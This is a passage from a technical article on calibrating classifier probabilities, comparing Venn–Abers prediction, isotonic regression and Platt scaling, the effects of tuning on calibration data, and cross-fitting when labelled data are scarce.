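where GM is the geometric mean over the folds. This amounts to merging each pair separately and then averaging the log-odds. For example, the pairs (0.5, 1) and (0.3, 0.4) merge to 0.67 and 0.36, and the combined probability is 0.52.

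The cross version has no proven calibration guarantee, and it requires training K classifiers. Its probabilities lie between 1/(k + 2) and 1 − 1/(k + 2), where k is the size of the largest fold, so it needs a fold of at least 998 cases to predict a risk as low as one in 1,000.

Random forests offer another way to avoid setting data aside. Each tree trains on a resample that leaves out some cases, so the trees that did not train on a case can score it. Johansson, Löfström and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Venn Predictors Using Random Forests*, found that calibrating on these scores gave narrower intervals and more accurate models than a separate calibration set on every data set they tried. But if the whole forest scores the new case, that case is no longer strictly interchangeable with the calibration cases, and the proof above does not apply.

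### Nine very small data sets

Vovk and Petej tested their method on nine small public data sets, including credit applications, hepatitis patients and votes in the US Congress. They trained six learning methods on two thirds of each data set and tested them on the rest. Because retraining for every test case was slow, they also tried a simplified version that trains the classifier once on all the training data and then uses the same cases for calibration.

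This reuse breaks the guarantee. Vovk and Petej give an artificial example in which half of all cases are positive, but a classifier that recognises its training cases scores every new case higher than any of them. The simplified version then returns probabilities of about 2/3 and 1 for every new case, both above the true rate of 1/2.

The simplified version's Brier loss, averaged over 100 random splits, was still lower than that of isotonic regression in 52 of the 54 comparisons. The table counts the data sets, out of nine, on which each method had the lower loss, excluding ties in the published three-decimal figures.

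| Learning method | Simplified Venn–Abers better than isotonic | Simplified Venn–Abers better than raw scores | Isotonic better than raw scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single trees | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Bagged trees | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Logistic regression | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Naive Bayes | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Neural networks | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| Support vector machines with Platt's sigmoid | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 52 | 35 | 9 |

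The two exceptions were naive Bayes on the labour-relations and voting data, where isotonic regression's root mean squared error (the square root of the Brier loss) was lower by 0.003 and 0.001. The median advantage of the simplified version was also small, at 0.007. Its largest advantage was for neural networks on the hepatitis data, where it reduced the error from 0.427 to 0.379.

Isotonic regression was a weak baseline because it also reused the training cases, and it improved on the raw scores in only nine comparisons. It changed little for single trees, since a leaf's frequency already matches its own training cases. The 52 wins therefore show that the second fit limits the damage from overfitting when the same data are used for training and calibration. The comparisons did not test the inductive version against isotonic regression on a separate calibration set, which Vovk and colleagues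 did later on the Adult census data. The 54 comparisons also share nine data sets, so they are not independent.

Venn–Abers has a clearer advantage in log loss. Isotonic regression had an infinite loss in all 54 comparisons, while both Venn–Abers versions always had a finite one. For naive Bayes on the labour data, the simplified version reduced the loss of the raw scores from 1.854 to 0.296. Calibration was less useful for bagged trees, whose raw scores were already good, and on the liver data it raised their loss from 0.609 to 0.707.

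The full version, which has the guarantee, did no better overall than the simplified one. With its best learning method, each version had the lowest log loss on four data sets. With logistic regression on the labour data, the full version had a log loss of 0.687, compared with 0.297 for the simplified version. The full version's root mean squared error was 0.498. Predicting 0.5 for every case would give a log loss of 0.693 and a root mean squared error of 0.500. Logistic regression probably had enough features to fit the new case with either label, which would push p₀ towards 0 and p₁ towards 1.

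## Tuning six learners on the calibration set: the Adult census experiment

The calibration maps described so far assume a finished classifier, but an analyst must first choose its hyperparameters, and the calibration set is a convenient place to compare them. When Vovk and colleagues tested the inductive version of Venn–Abers prediction, they tuned each learner on the calibration set, then fitted Platt scaling, isotonic regression and Venn–Abers prediction to the same cases. Their main data were the 48,842 records of the Adult census data set, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

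### The settings and the loss

The six learners came from Weka, a free machine-learning program. Vovk and colleagues left most settings at Weka's defaults and tuned the following:

| Learner | Tuned setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Single trees (Weka's version of C4.5) | pruning confidence | a lower value removes more branches |
| Bagged trees | pruning confidence | the same, in every tree |
| Logistic regression | ridge | a higher value keeps the weights smaller |
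| Neural network | learning rate, momentum | the size of each training step, and how much of the last step carries over |
| Support vector machine (linear) | C | a higher value penalises training errors more, relative to complexity |
| Naive Bayes | none | |

For each learner, they chose the values with the lowest Brier loss on the calibration set. They ruled out log loss because it is often infinite for isotonic regression, which can give a probability of 0 to a case that turns out positive. An infinite loss is useless for tuning because a setting with one such mistake ties with a setting that has fifty. Each of these mistakes has a Brier loss of 1, so the Brier loss still distinguishes the two settings.

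However, isotonic regression can have an infinite log loss only on cases that were not used to fit it, such as a test set or a held-out fold. On the cases used to fit it, the loss is always finite, because a step at 0 contains no positives and a step at 1 contains no negatives. Raw tree scores are a more direct problem for tuning, since a leaf without positive training cases gives a score of 0 to any calibration case that reaches it, even a positive one.

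Vovk and colleagues do not say whether they computed the Brier loss from the raw scores or from calibrated probabilities. They must have converted the support vector machine's scores, because its raw scores can be any number. The two versions of the loss can favour different settings.

### Results with 32,561 training records

Vovk and colleagues kept the data set's usual split into 32,561 training and 16,281 test records. They divided the training records between a proper training set and a calibration set in ratios from 1:1 to 4:1, which left from 16,280 down to 6,512 records for calibration. These ratios correspond to two to five folds in the cross version of Venn–Abers prediction. For that version, they used the total Brier loss over the folds to choose one value of each setting for all of them.

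They scaled both losses so that predicting one half for every case gives a loss of exactly 1. The log loss therefore uses base-2 logarithms, and the Brier loss is four times the one defined earlier. On this scale, predicting the overall rate of about 24% for everyone gives a Brier loss of about 0.73.

Cross Venn–Abers tended to have the lowest loss for all six learners. Inductive Venn–Abers and isotonic regression had nearly the same Brier loss, as expected with so many calibration cases, since one extra case hardly changes the fit. For logistic regression, the Brier losses of the raw scores, isotonic regression and both Venn–Abers versions lay within about 0.0025 of one another. Platt scaling's loss for this learner was too high to fit on the plot. Vovk and colleagues applied the sigmoid to the raw probabilities instead of their log-odds, which harms scores that are already close to calibrated.

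Isotonic regression often failed completely on log loss. In the shorter conference paper, *Large-scale probabilistic predictors with and without guarantees of validity*, Vovk, Petej and Fedorova report that all the method's log losses for the support vector machine were infinite, but the longer paper has one finite value. The discrepancy matters little, since a single test case can make the loss infinite.

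A large enough test set will almost always contain such a case. Vovk and colleagues show this for any fixed classifier and calibration set, provided that new cases sometimes score below the lowest calibration score and that some of those cases are positive. If such a positive case occurs once in 10,000, a test set of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none, but a test set of 43,842 has only about a 1% chance. Whether the log loss is infinite therefore depends partly on the size of the test set.

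In a further experiment on Adult, they shuffled the records and varied the ratio of the proper training set to the calibration set from 1:9 to 9:1. For most learners, five and ten folds gave similar results. Logistic regression got worse as the proper training set grew, and they suggest that the shrinking calibration set may be the cause. This is plausible because logistic regression has few parameters, so a few thousand cases are already enough to train it well.

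### Results with 5,000 records

To see what happens with fewer data, Vovk and colleagues used only the first 5,000 records. They trained on 4,000, tuned and calibrated on 1,000, and tested on the remaining 43,842. The log losses were as follows:

| Learner | Isotonic regression | Platt scaling | Venn–Abers, inductive | Venn–Abers, cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single trees | infinite | 0.5226 | 0.5117 | 0.5102 |
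| Bagged trees | infinite | 0.4949 | 0.4733 | 0.4602 |
| Logistic regression | infinite | 0.5111 | 0.4981 | 0.4948 |
| Naive Bayes | infinite | 0.5534 | 0.4839 | 0.4747 |
| Neural networks | infinite | 0.5175 | 0.5023 | 0.4805 |
| Support vector machines | infinite | 0.5221 | 0.5015 | 0.4997 |

The Brier losses, multiplied by four, were:

| Learner | Isotonic regression | Platt scaling | Venn–Abers, inductive | Venn–Abers, cross |
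|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single trees | 0.4378 | 0.4463 | 0.4370 | 0.4368 |
| Bagged trees | 0.4153 | 0.4225 | 0.4123 | 0.3990 |
| Logistic regression | 0.4417 | 0.4470 | 0.4377 | 0.4342 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.4329 | 0.4670 | 0.4311 | 0.4227 |
| Neural networks | 0.4574 | 0.4525 | 0.4440 | 0.4234 |
| Support vector machines | 0.4450 | 0.4550 | 0.4408 | 0.4375 |

The inductive version beat isotonic regression for every learner, but five of the six Brier differences are 0.0042 or less, or about 0.001 on the ordinary scale. The difference for neural networks is 0.0134. With 1,000 calibration cases, isotonic regression had a lower Brier loss than Platt scaling for every learner except neural networks, in line with the rule of thumb from the 2005 study. Platt scaling was at a disadvantage with the learners whose scores are already probabilities, but it also lost on the support vector machine, for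 which Platt designed it.

The cross version may do better for several reasons. It trains several classifiers and combines them, and it uses every record for both training and calibration. It also tunes on held-out scores for all 5,000 records, while the inductive version tunes on 1,000. Better tuning can't explain why the cross version lowered the Brier loss of naive Bayes from 0.4311 to 0.4227, because naive Bayes has no settings to tune, but it may have contributed to the larger gain for neural networks.

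The large test set makes these figures precise for one choice of 1,000 calibration records. The tables come from that single split, and a different 1,000 records might have changed the smaller differences. The tables also do not compare double use with separate sets for tuning and calibration, so they cannot show how much harm, if any, double use does. Neither tuning nor calibration used the test records, so the reported losses already include any such harm.

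### Using the training set for everything

Vovk and colleagues also tried training, tuning and calibrating on all 32,561 records, with no held-out data. This often gave good results on the larger data sets. But for bagged trees, which otherwise had the lowest losses on Adult, it gave very poor results with Platt scaling, isotonic regression and Venn–Abers prediction.

The way bagging works explains much of this. *Projected random forests and conformal prediction of circular data* (2024) reports that about 36.8% of the trees did not train on a particular case, so about 63% did. If the trees are fully grown and reproduce their training labels, every positive training case scores at least 0.63 and every negative one at most 0.37, so the two classes look perfectly separated even if the features are pure noise. A calibration map fitted to these scores turns a new case's 0.65 into a probability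 close to 1, although 0.65 may have been about right. Weka prunes some branches of its trees, so the real separation was probably less complete. Scoring each case only with the trees that did not train on it avoids the problem.

Tuning on the training set may have made matters worse. Vovk and colleagues defend it by saying that none of the tuned settings are "hyperparameters", since they do not directly control the flexibility of the fitted rule, but most of them do control it directly. Pruning confidence determines how many branches a tree keeps, and so how many different probabilities it can give. The ridge limits the weights of a logistic regression, and C does the same for a support vector machine. The claim is defensible only for the learning rate and momentum, which control how the network searches for its weights. Even these affect flexibility indirectly, since a network that takes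 small steps for a fixed number of rounds may stop before it has fitted the noise.

For the ridge, a short proof shows why the distinction matters. Let L be the training log loss and R the sum of the squared weights. Training with ridge λ minimises L + λR. Suppose a weak ridge λ leads to L₁ and R₁, and a stronger ridge μ leads to L₂ and R₂. Each solution is the best one for its own ridge, so

L₁ + λR₁ ≤ L₂ + λR₂ and L₂ + μR₂ ≤ L₁ + μR₁.

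Adding the two inequalities gives R₂ ≤ R₁, and the first one then gives L₁ ≤ L₂, so the weaker ridge never has the higher training log loss. The same argument applies to C and the hinge loss. The Brier loss that Vovk and colleagues used need not follow this rule exactly, but it usually does. Tuning on the training set therefore tends to select the weakest regularization available.

With 32,561 records and about a hundred feature columns, a linear classifier can't overfit much even at its loosest setting, so the mistake probably did little harm to logistic regression or the linear support vector machine. Trees can grow larger with more data, so it could harm them more. The poor results for bagged trees may come from both too little pruning and a calibration map fitted to training scores, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

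### The other data sets

Vovk and colleagues repeated the experiment on five more data sets. For the forest-cover data, they trained and calibrated on 5,000 cases and tested on 25,000. They split each of the insurance, bank-marketing, spam and German Credit data sets two to one between training and testing. On the first four data sets, the cross version was again usually the best. The results from using the training set for everything were so unstable that Vovk and colleagues suggest readers may prefer to ignore them.

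German Credit was much harder. It has only 1,000 cases, so at a ratio of 4:1 about 133 remained for both tuning and calibration. All the methods did poorly, and none was consistently best. The scale of one Brier plot runs past 1, which is the loss from predicting one half for everyone. Always predicting the data set's 30% rate of bad credit would give a loss of 0.84. Vovk and colleagues note that the two Venn–Abers versions were stable and avoided the occasional bad failures of the other methods. With so few cases, a poor result could come from the tuning, the calibration map or the classifier itself.

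### How much better the winner looks than it is

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana had already argued in 2005 that needing a calibration set is not a drawback, because the same cases can also be used to choose the model. Their own selection was more extensive than the one on Adult, covering neural networks of many sizes, support vector machines with many kernels and ten styles of decision tree. For each learner and calibration map, they kept the model that did best on the 1,000 calibration cases. A separate set for selection would have left them fewer cases for either training or calibration.

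The objection is that the winner of such a comparison is partly lucky. Suppose 20 settings are equally good, and the Brier loss of each varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 0.2. With n calibration cases, the random error of each average is 0.2/√n. The lowest of 20 independent errors is on average 1.87 standard deviations below zero, so the winner looks better than it is by about

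1.87 × 0.2 / √n,

which is 0.012 with 1,000 cases and 0.037 with 100. On the scale of the Adult tables, these figures are 0.047 and 0.15, several times larger than most of the differences between calibration methods.

Different settings of the same learner are unlikely to make independent errors. If a high earner works in an occupation where few people earn much, a logistic regression will be wrong about that person with almost any ridge penalty. When the errors of every pair of settings have correlation r, the optimism is multiplied by √(1 − r). At a correlation of 0.95, it falls to 0.0026 with 1,000 cases and 0.0083 with 100. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports the same effect for image classifiers, whose similarity lets researchers reuse a test set longer before overfitting it.

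Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured the optimism on real data. They reanalysed earlier experiments in which random search tried 500 settings per learner on ten binary problems. In the simplest design, 20% of the labelled cases served as the validation set. Schneider and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the gap between the winner's test loss and its validation loss. Adding up the model's terms gives these estimates for log loss:

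| Labelled cases | Validation cases | Penalised logistic regression | XGBoost | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | 0.027 | 0.038 | 0.047 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.014 | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.022 |

XGBoost and CatBoost are programs for boosting trees. The model assumes that the effects of learner and data size add up, so individual entries are rough. The experiments also retrained each winner on all the labelled cases before testing, which probably narrowed the gaps.

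For penalised logistic regression with 100 validation cases, the measured gap in accuracy is 0.030. In theory, the expected gap would be about 0.12 if 500 equally good settings had independent errors and an accuracy of 80%. The measured gap is a quarter of that, partly because the settings make similar errors and partly because many of them are too inaccurate to be selected by luck.

A winning setting may look better than it is and still be the right choice. To see whether tuning did harm, Schneider and colleagues compared each winner with the settings that had led earlier in the same search, across several large collections of tuning runs. They left out runs where tuning had little benefit to lose. In about 60% of the remaining runs, no earlier leader had a lower test loss. In about 10%, the final winner did worse on the test set than the setting the search started from.

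In the experiments with 500 settings, tuning on log loss was slightly more likely to cause this kind of harm than tuning on accuracy, but the harm was less than half as large when it occurred. This supports tuning on a proper loss, as Vovk and colleagues did, although Schneider and colleagues did not test the Brier loss in those experiments.

### What the optimism does to the calibration map

If the chosen scores agree with the calibration labels partly by luck, a map fitted to the same cases will be slightly too confident. As a rough calculation, suppose a classifier sorts 1,000 calibration cases into two equal groups with true rates of 80% and 20%. If the observed rates are more extreme than the true rates by d, the average Brier loss falls by about 0.6d. An optimism of 0.0026 then corresponds to rates that are too extreme by about 0.4 percentage points, which is less than the ordinary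 random error of 1.8 points for a rate based on 500 cases.

Splitting the calibration set in half removes the 0.4-point bias but raises the random error to 2.5 points. Double use leaves a total error of about √(1.8² + 0.4²), or 1.84 points, so it is clearly better in this example. With 100 cases, both kinds of error are about three times as large, and double use is still better. If the 20 settings had independent errors, the bias would be about 2 points, and splitting would be slightly better. A separate tuning set therefore becomes more useful as an analyst compares more settings, or more varied ones.

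Random error can push a rate in either direction, while the bias from selection always pushes it towards 0 or 1. The bias may therefore matter more than its size suggests to a user whose decision threshold is near 0 or 1.

### Does the Venn–Abers guarantee survive?

The guarantee for the inductive version requires a classifier that does not depend on the calibration cases. Tuning on the calibration set breaks this condition, even though the tuning does not use the new case's label. Vovk and colleagues do not discuss this, so what follows is a deduction from their proof.

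In that proof, the classifier is fixed, so an observer can compute every score without knowing which case is new. If the setting was chosen using the other cases, the scores may depend on which case is new. The proof then no longer applies, because the observer can't compute the scores without that information.

A small example shows that the guarantee can fail. Suppose the only feature, x, and the label are independent fair coin tosses. One setting gives a score of 0.8 when x is 1 and 0.2 when x is 0, and the other does the reverse. The analyst chooses the setting with the lower Brier loss on two calibration cases, or the first setting if the losses are equal. The two calibration cases and the new one have 64 equally likely combinations of features and labels. In ten of them, the fit with the correct label gives the new case a probability of 1/3, but the new case is positive in four of the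 ten, or 40%. When the fit gives 2/3, the true rate is 60%. If the analyst always uses the first setting, the rates are exactly 1/3 and 2/3.

Research on conformal prediction, a related family of methods, has reached the same conclusion. These methods output a set or range meant to contain the true value at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. Liang, Zhu and Barber (2024), in *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection*, explain that choosing a model on the calibration cases treats the new case differently from the calibration cases, which removes the symmetry the guarantee needs. A theorem in *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025) requires the selection rule to be independent of the calibration data. In *Calibration Count Reuse* (2026), the criterion for safe reuse likewise excludes penalties tuned on outcomes, unless a separate argument justifies them.

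In practice, reusing the calibration cases to choose a model can do little damage. On a protein data set, Liang and colleagues chose among 400 models with 500 calibration cases, aiming for ranges that contained the true value 90% of the time. The ranges contained it 88.1% of the time when they reused the cases and 90.2% when they split the cases in half, though the split made the ranges about 6% wider. In simulations with 100 calibration cases, coverage with reuse fell further below the target as the number of models grew. *SpeedCP* (2025), which tunes two settings of another conformal method, found similar results with reuse and with a split.

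Liang and colleagues also restore the guarantee without splitting, by including the new case in the selection once for each value it might have. The same idea should work for Venn–Abers prediction, because the original version already retrains the classifier with the new case under each label, and its proof allows tuning to be part of that training. For each possible label, an analyst who has trained 20 classifiers would add the new case's squared error to each classifier's total, then use the classifier with the lowest total in the fit for that label.

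This modified procedure gives the same pair of probabilities as ordinary double use unless the new case changes which setting is chosen. One case adds between 0 and 1 to each setting's total Brier loss, so with 1,000 calibration cases, the new case cannot change the choice if the best setting leads by more than 0.001 in average loss. Between similar settings, a much smaller lead is usually enough, because both make nearly the same error on the new case. Ordinary double use therefore departs from the guarantee only to the extent that single cases can change the chosen setting. This doesn't directly affect the Adult tables, because they report merged probabilities, which have no guarantee anyway.

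### A third split, inner tuning and nested cross-validation

An analyst can avoid double use in three common ways. The table compares them for 5,000 labelled cases, 20 settings and five folds. All three use a separate test set.

| Procedure | Cases that choose the setting | Cases that fit the map | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double use | 1,000 | the same 1,000 | 20 |
| Third split | 500 | another 500 | 20 |
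| Tuning inside the proper training set | 4,000 | 1,000 | 101 |
| Nested cross-validation | 4,000 for each outer fold | 5,000, in five folds of 1,000 | 505 |

The third split is the simplest option and keeps the Venn–Abers guarantee, but it makes both tuning and calibration noisier. The evidence for it is weak. Schneider and colleagues cite an experiment by Lévesque (2018) on 118 data sets, in which choosing the final support vector machine on an extra held-out set worsened its predictions on new cases because less data remained for tuning.

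Tuning inside the proper training set uses cross-validation on those 4,000 cases. For each setting, the analyst trains on four fifths of the cases and scores the remaining fifth, repeating this until every fifth has been scored, then retrains with the best setting on all 4,000. This doesn't use the calibration cases, so the calibration map is free of selection bias and the guarantee holds. The random error of each setting's loss is also about half that of double use, because the choice is based on 4,000 held-out scores. The drawbacks are that tuning takes five times as much computation and that the settings are chosen for classifiers trained on 3,200 cases, while the final one trains on 4,000 and may need a slightly different amount of regularisation.

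Schneider and colleagues' measurements support cross-validation for small data sets. They tuned penalised logistic regression on 500 labelled cases, with accuracy as the criterion. The selected setting's validation error was too low by about 0.03 with a single validation set and by about 0.01 with five-fold cross-validation. Its test error exceeded that of the best setting in the search by about 0.011 with the single set and 0.005 with cross-validation. Repeating the cross-validation five times with new folds lowered both cross-validation figures further.

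Nested cross-validation repeats the inner tuning for each outer fold. In each of five rounds, the analyst sets aside a different fifth of the data, tunes and trains on the rest, and scores the cases set aside. Every case then has a score from a classifier trained and tuned without it. The analyst can use these scores to fit calibration maps, or to estimate how well the whole procedure works when no test set is available, but doing both would again be double use. The rounds may also choose different settings, so the result describes the tuning procedure, not a single classifier.

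For the cross version on Adult, Vovk and colleagues chose one value of each setting from the losses on all the folds, so each case influenced the settings of the classifiers that later scored it. Full nesting would have avoided this but required about five times as many training runs. That would have been feasible for the small experiment, whose classifiers train on 4,000 records, and it would have shown how much of the cross version's low loss came from using the same cases for tuning and scoring.

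## Calibration when labelled data are few

The observed rate of positives among n cases has a standard error of √(q(1 − q)/n), where q is the true rate. For 20 calibration cases with nearly the same score and a true rate of 0.10, the standard error is 0.067, two thirds of the rate itself. About 12% of such groups contain no positives, which gives an estimate of exactly zero, and about 13% contain four or more, which gives an estimate of 0.20 or higher. With 200 cases, the standard error falls to 0.021, and a group almost never contains no positives.

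A doctor who treats anyone with a risk of at least 7.5% should treat a patient whose score falls in this block, because the patient's true risk is 10%. But 39% of blocks of 20 contain fewer than two positives, which gives an estimated risk of at most 5%, so the doctor would not treat the patient. With blocks of 200, the estimate would fall below the threshold about 9% of the time.

The analyst can see this happen by splitting the same data again. If the labelled data contain 200 such cases and a random tenth of them go into the calibration set, a different random split changes the patient's probability by about 0.064 in either direction, nearly as much as a fresh sample would. Averaging over many splits removes the variation due to the split, leaving only the variation of 0.021 that comes from having 200 cases in total.

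A curve uses the cases more economically than separate rates do. If the curve has the right shape, the standard error of a fitted probability P is approximately

√( P(1 − P)h ),

where h, the leverage, measures how strongly a case's own label affects its fitted value. Over n calibration cases, the leverages average k/n for a map with k parameters. With 100 cases and P = 0.1, the typical error is about 0.042 for Platt's two parameters, 0.052 for the three of beta calibration and 0.095 for ten bins. Isotonic regression chooses its own blocks, and those at the ends of the scale may hold only one or two cases, which helps explain why it lost to the sigmoid on small sets in the 2005 learning curves.

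*Random Forest Calibration* reports large differences between calibration methods on the sonar data, which have 208 cases, about 21 of them used for calibration. Platt scaling lowered a tuned forest's log loss from 0.444 to 0.417, while Venn–Abers prediction raised it to 0.462, beta calibration to 0.824 and isotonic regression to 2.378. Platt scaling's softened targets may explain why it did so much better than beta calibration, which has only one more parameter.

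### How much one person's risk can change

The classifier's scores also depend on which cases it trained on. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) measured this for patients with ovarian tumours. They drew 100 random training samples from synthetic records that imitated 1,022 real patients, fitted the same kind of logistic regression to each sample, and used all 100 models to estimate the risk of cancer for the same 100 patients.

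| Training cases | Average 95% range of one patient's risk | Widest range for any patient | Models that disagree with the majority decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 6% |
| 2,000 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 1% |

The decision was whether to recommend surgery, using a risk threshold of 10%. The ranges shrink with the square root of the sample size, as expected from the arithmetic above. A standard sample-size formula gave a minimum of only 359 patients, which even the smallest samples would have met.

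Average performance hardly changed with sample size. The chance of ranking a patient with cancer above a patient without cancer was always 0.92 or 0.93, and the average calibration index was always 0.11. Calibration is measured over groups, so errors for individuals can cancel out within a group.

More data helped much less when Barreñada and colleagues also varied the modelling method, the definitions of the measurements and the hospital that supplied the training data. The average range was then 0.46 with 400 training cases and 0.39 with 10,000. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* (Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 6,087 patients with a suspected blood clot in a deep vein. One patient's predicted risk was 0.36 with logistic regression, 0.37 with a neural network and 0.03 with a random forest. Another patient's was 0.028 with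 regularised logistic regression and 0.011 without regularisation, on opposite sides of the 2% threshold commonly used in diagnosing these clots.

Sample-size rules based on average calibration can overlook how much calibration varies between samples. *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025) gives an example where 300 people are enough for an expected calibration slope of 0.9. The slope is the multiplier that a model's log-odds would need to match the outcomes, so 1 is ideal and lower values indicate overconfidence. But across samples of 300, the slope varied widely, and so did the estimated risk for a person whose true risk was 27%.

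Flexible models are less stable, and some produce different predictions even when retrained on the same data. In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) trained each of several models 100 times on simulated data. With 500 training cases, logistic regression had a log loss of 0.523, and a neural network with two hidden layers had a log loss of 0.536. For people with a true risk of 40% to 50%, the central 95% of the predictions spanned 0.26 for logistic regression and 0.49 for the network. With 5,000 cases, the spans were 0.08 and 0.15.

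Miller and Blume then kept the training data fixed and changed only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the order of its training steps. Logistic regression with a deterministic fitting program gave identical predictions every time, but the network's predictions spanned 0.14 with 500 cases. That is about 28% of the 0.49 span from new training data, although Miller and Blume call the two effects comparable. It is still enough to change many decisions near a threshold. In data on deaths after heart attacks, the predictions varied most for high-risk patients, well above the 7% threshold, so the variation changed fewer decisions.

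A calibration map can't remove this instability, because it assigns a probability to whatever score the classifier produces. Holding out cases for calibration can make the instability worse by leaving fewer for training. With few labels, it therefore helps to use every case for both training and calibration, as long as the classifier that scores a case for calibration wasn't trained on that case.

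### Generating extra calibration scores

Alasalmi, Suutala and colleagues (2020), in *Better Classifier Calibration for Small Data Sets*, tested a way to calibrate classifiers when labelled data are few. They used six data sets of 714 to 1,536 cases and four classifiers: naive Bayes, a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, a random forest of 500 trees and a neural network with one hidden layer. Their main calibration map was an ensemble of near-isotonic regressions. This method allows the map to fall as the score rises but penalises such falls, and it combines maps fitted with different penalties.

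The standard approach held out a tenth of each training set, which left 64 to 138 cases for calibration. This raised the log loss in 23 of the 24 combinations of learner and data set. Only naive Bayes on the biodegradation data improved. Its raw probabilities were so poor that even 94 calibration cases reduced the squared error from 0.248 to 0.135.

To generate more calibration scores, Alasalmi and colleagues repeatedly split the training set at random, trained a classifier on one part and scored the other. They pooled the pairs of scores and labels, fitted the map to them, and applied it to a classifier trained on the whole training set. In a second version, they sorted the pairs into groups and replaced each group with its average score and proportion of positives before fitting the map. The table gives the log losses for the random forest.

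| Data set | Cases | Held-out calibration cases | No calibration | Held-out set | Generated scores | Generated and grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biodegradation | 1,055 | 94 | 0.693 | 2.833 | 1.046 | 0.688 |
| Blood donation | 748 | 67 | 2.794 | 3.616 | 2.880 | 0.997 |
| Contraceptive use | 1,473 | 132 | 1.228 | 1.533 | 1.454 | 1.123 |
| Letters O and Q | 1,536 | 138 | 0.210 | 0.433 | 0.134 | 0.094 |
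| Mammography | 831 | 74 | 1.556 | 3.729 | 2.697 | 0.935 |
| Titanic survival | 714 | 64 | 1.130 | 3.344 | 2.019 | 0.863 |

Grouping accounted for most of the difference. Without it, the map could still assign probabilities close to 0 or 1 from a few pairs, while the proportion of positives in a group is usually less extreme. The grouped version also lowered the log loss of naive Bayes on all six data sets, but it usually had little effect on the results for support vector machines and neural networks.

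The method generates new scores but no new labels. A case that appears 50 times in the pool has 50 slightly different scores but always the same label. For the biodegradation data, the method increases the number of labels used for calibration from 94 to the roughly 950 in the training set. Further repetition reduces the noise from the random splits, but not the noise from having only about 950 labels.

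A test on artificial data, with 100 cases in each class, measured error against the true probabilities instead of labels. For the neural network, the mean squared error was 0.047 without calibration, 0.106 with a held-out set of about 18 cases and 0.039 with grouped generated scores. The corresponding errors for the random forest were 0.052, 0.088 and 0.039. For the support vector machine and naive Bayes, grouped generated scores only matched the uncalibrated probabilities.

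Platt scaling on the small held-out sets never improved the support vector machine's "uncalibrated" probabilities. A sigmoid had probably already been applied to these, since log loss requires probabilities and the software has a built-in option for producing them. If so, the comparison was between two versions of Platt scaling, and the one fitted on the held-out sets used far fewer cases.

One of the study's conclusions seems to result from a computing error. Alasalmi and colleagues also tested a Gaussian process classifier, a Bayesian method that should need no calibration, and report that it had the lowest log loss on five data sets by a clear margin. But on the mammography data, it had the same squared error as Bayesian logistic regression, 0.145, and exactly half the log loss, 0.452 against 0.904. The log losses reported for every model except the Gaussian process appear to be twice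 the usual value. If they are halved, the Gaussian process is not ahead on any of the six data sets. The comparisons within the table above are unaffected.

### Cross-fitting

In cross-fitting, each case gets its calibration score from a classifier trained on the other folds. The table compares the main cross-fitting methods against an ordinary held-out set, for 500 labelled cases and five folds. It also includes the out-of-bag methods for random forests.

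| Procedure | What scores the calibration cases | Cases per map | What scores new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out fifth | one classifier trained on 400 cases | 100 | the same classifier |
| Cross-fitting, averaged | five classifiers trained on 400 each | 100 | the same five, each with its own map |
| Cross-fitting, refitted | five classifiers trained on 400 each | 500 | one classifier trained on all 500 |
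| Out-of-bag, whole forest | for each case, the trees that did not train on it | 500 | all the trees |
| Out-of-bag, part of the forest | for each case, the trees that did not train on it | 499 | the out-of-bag trees of one calibration case |

scikit-learn offers both kinds of cross-fitting and averages by default. Its guide expects the average to be slightly more accurate, because combining several classifiers usually helps, and recommends refitting mainly to save time and memory.

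With averaging, each map matches its own classifier, but the average of calibrated probabilities is not calibrated in general. Suppose half of all patients have a disease, and two tests for it are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. The calibrated probability of disease based on either test alone is 0.8 after a positive result and 0.2 after a negative one. When both tests are positive, the average is 0.8, but the true probability is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94. *Random Forest Calibration* cites two studies in which calibrating the members of an ensemble before averaging them made the final calibration worse. The effect should be smaller in cross-fitting, because any two of the five classifiers share three quarters of their training cases and therefore mostly agree.

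With isotonic regression, averaging also makes probabilities of exactly 0 rarer. Each map is noisy because it is based on only 100 cases, but a new case gets a probability of exactly 0 only if all five maps give it 0.

Refitting creates a different mismatch, because the map is fitted to scores from classifiers trained on 400 cases, while the deployed classifier is trained on 500. If the extra cases improve the classifier, its scores separate the classes better than those used to fit the map, and the calibrated probabilities are slightly underconfident. The size of this error depends on how much the classifier still improves between 400 and 500 cases. Using ten folds reduces the mismatch, since the classifiers then train on 450 cases. The pooled scores must also be on the same scale, which is risky to assume for a learner whose scores vary considerably between training runs.

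Using too many folds can make positives score lower than negatives. Suppose 50 of 100 cases are positive, and a classifier ignores the features and gives every case the positive rate in its training set. If each case is its own fold, every positive scores 49/99 and every negative scores 50/99. An unconstrained sigmoid fitted to these scores would fall steeply, while isotonic regression would correctly give every case 0.5. Stratified folds, which keep the class proportions the same in every fold, prevent this error.

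Rare classes also limit the number of folds. With eight positives and ten folds, at least two folds contain no positives, so under averaging, the calibration maps fitted on those folds have no data on the positive class. If a class is missing from a split's training data, scikit-learn gives it a probability of 0 in that split's contribution to the average.

### Out-of-bag calibration

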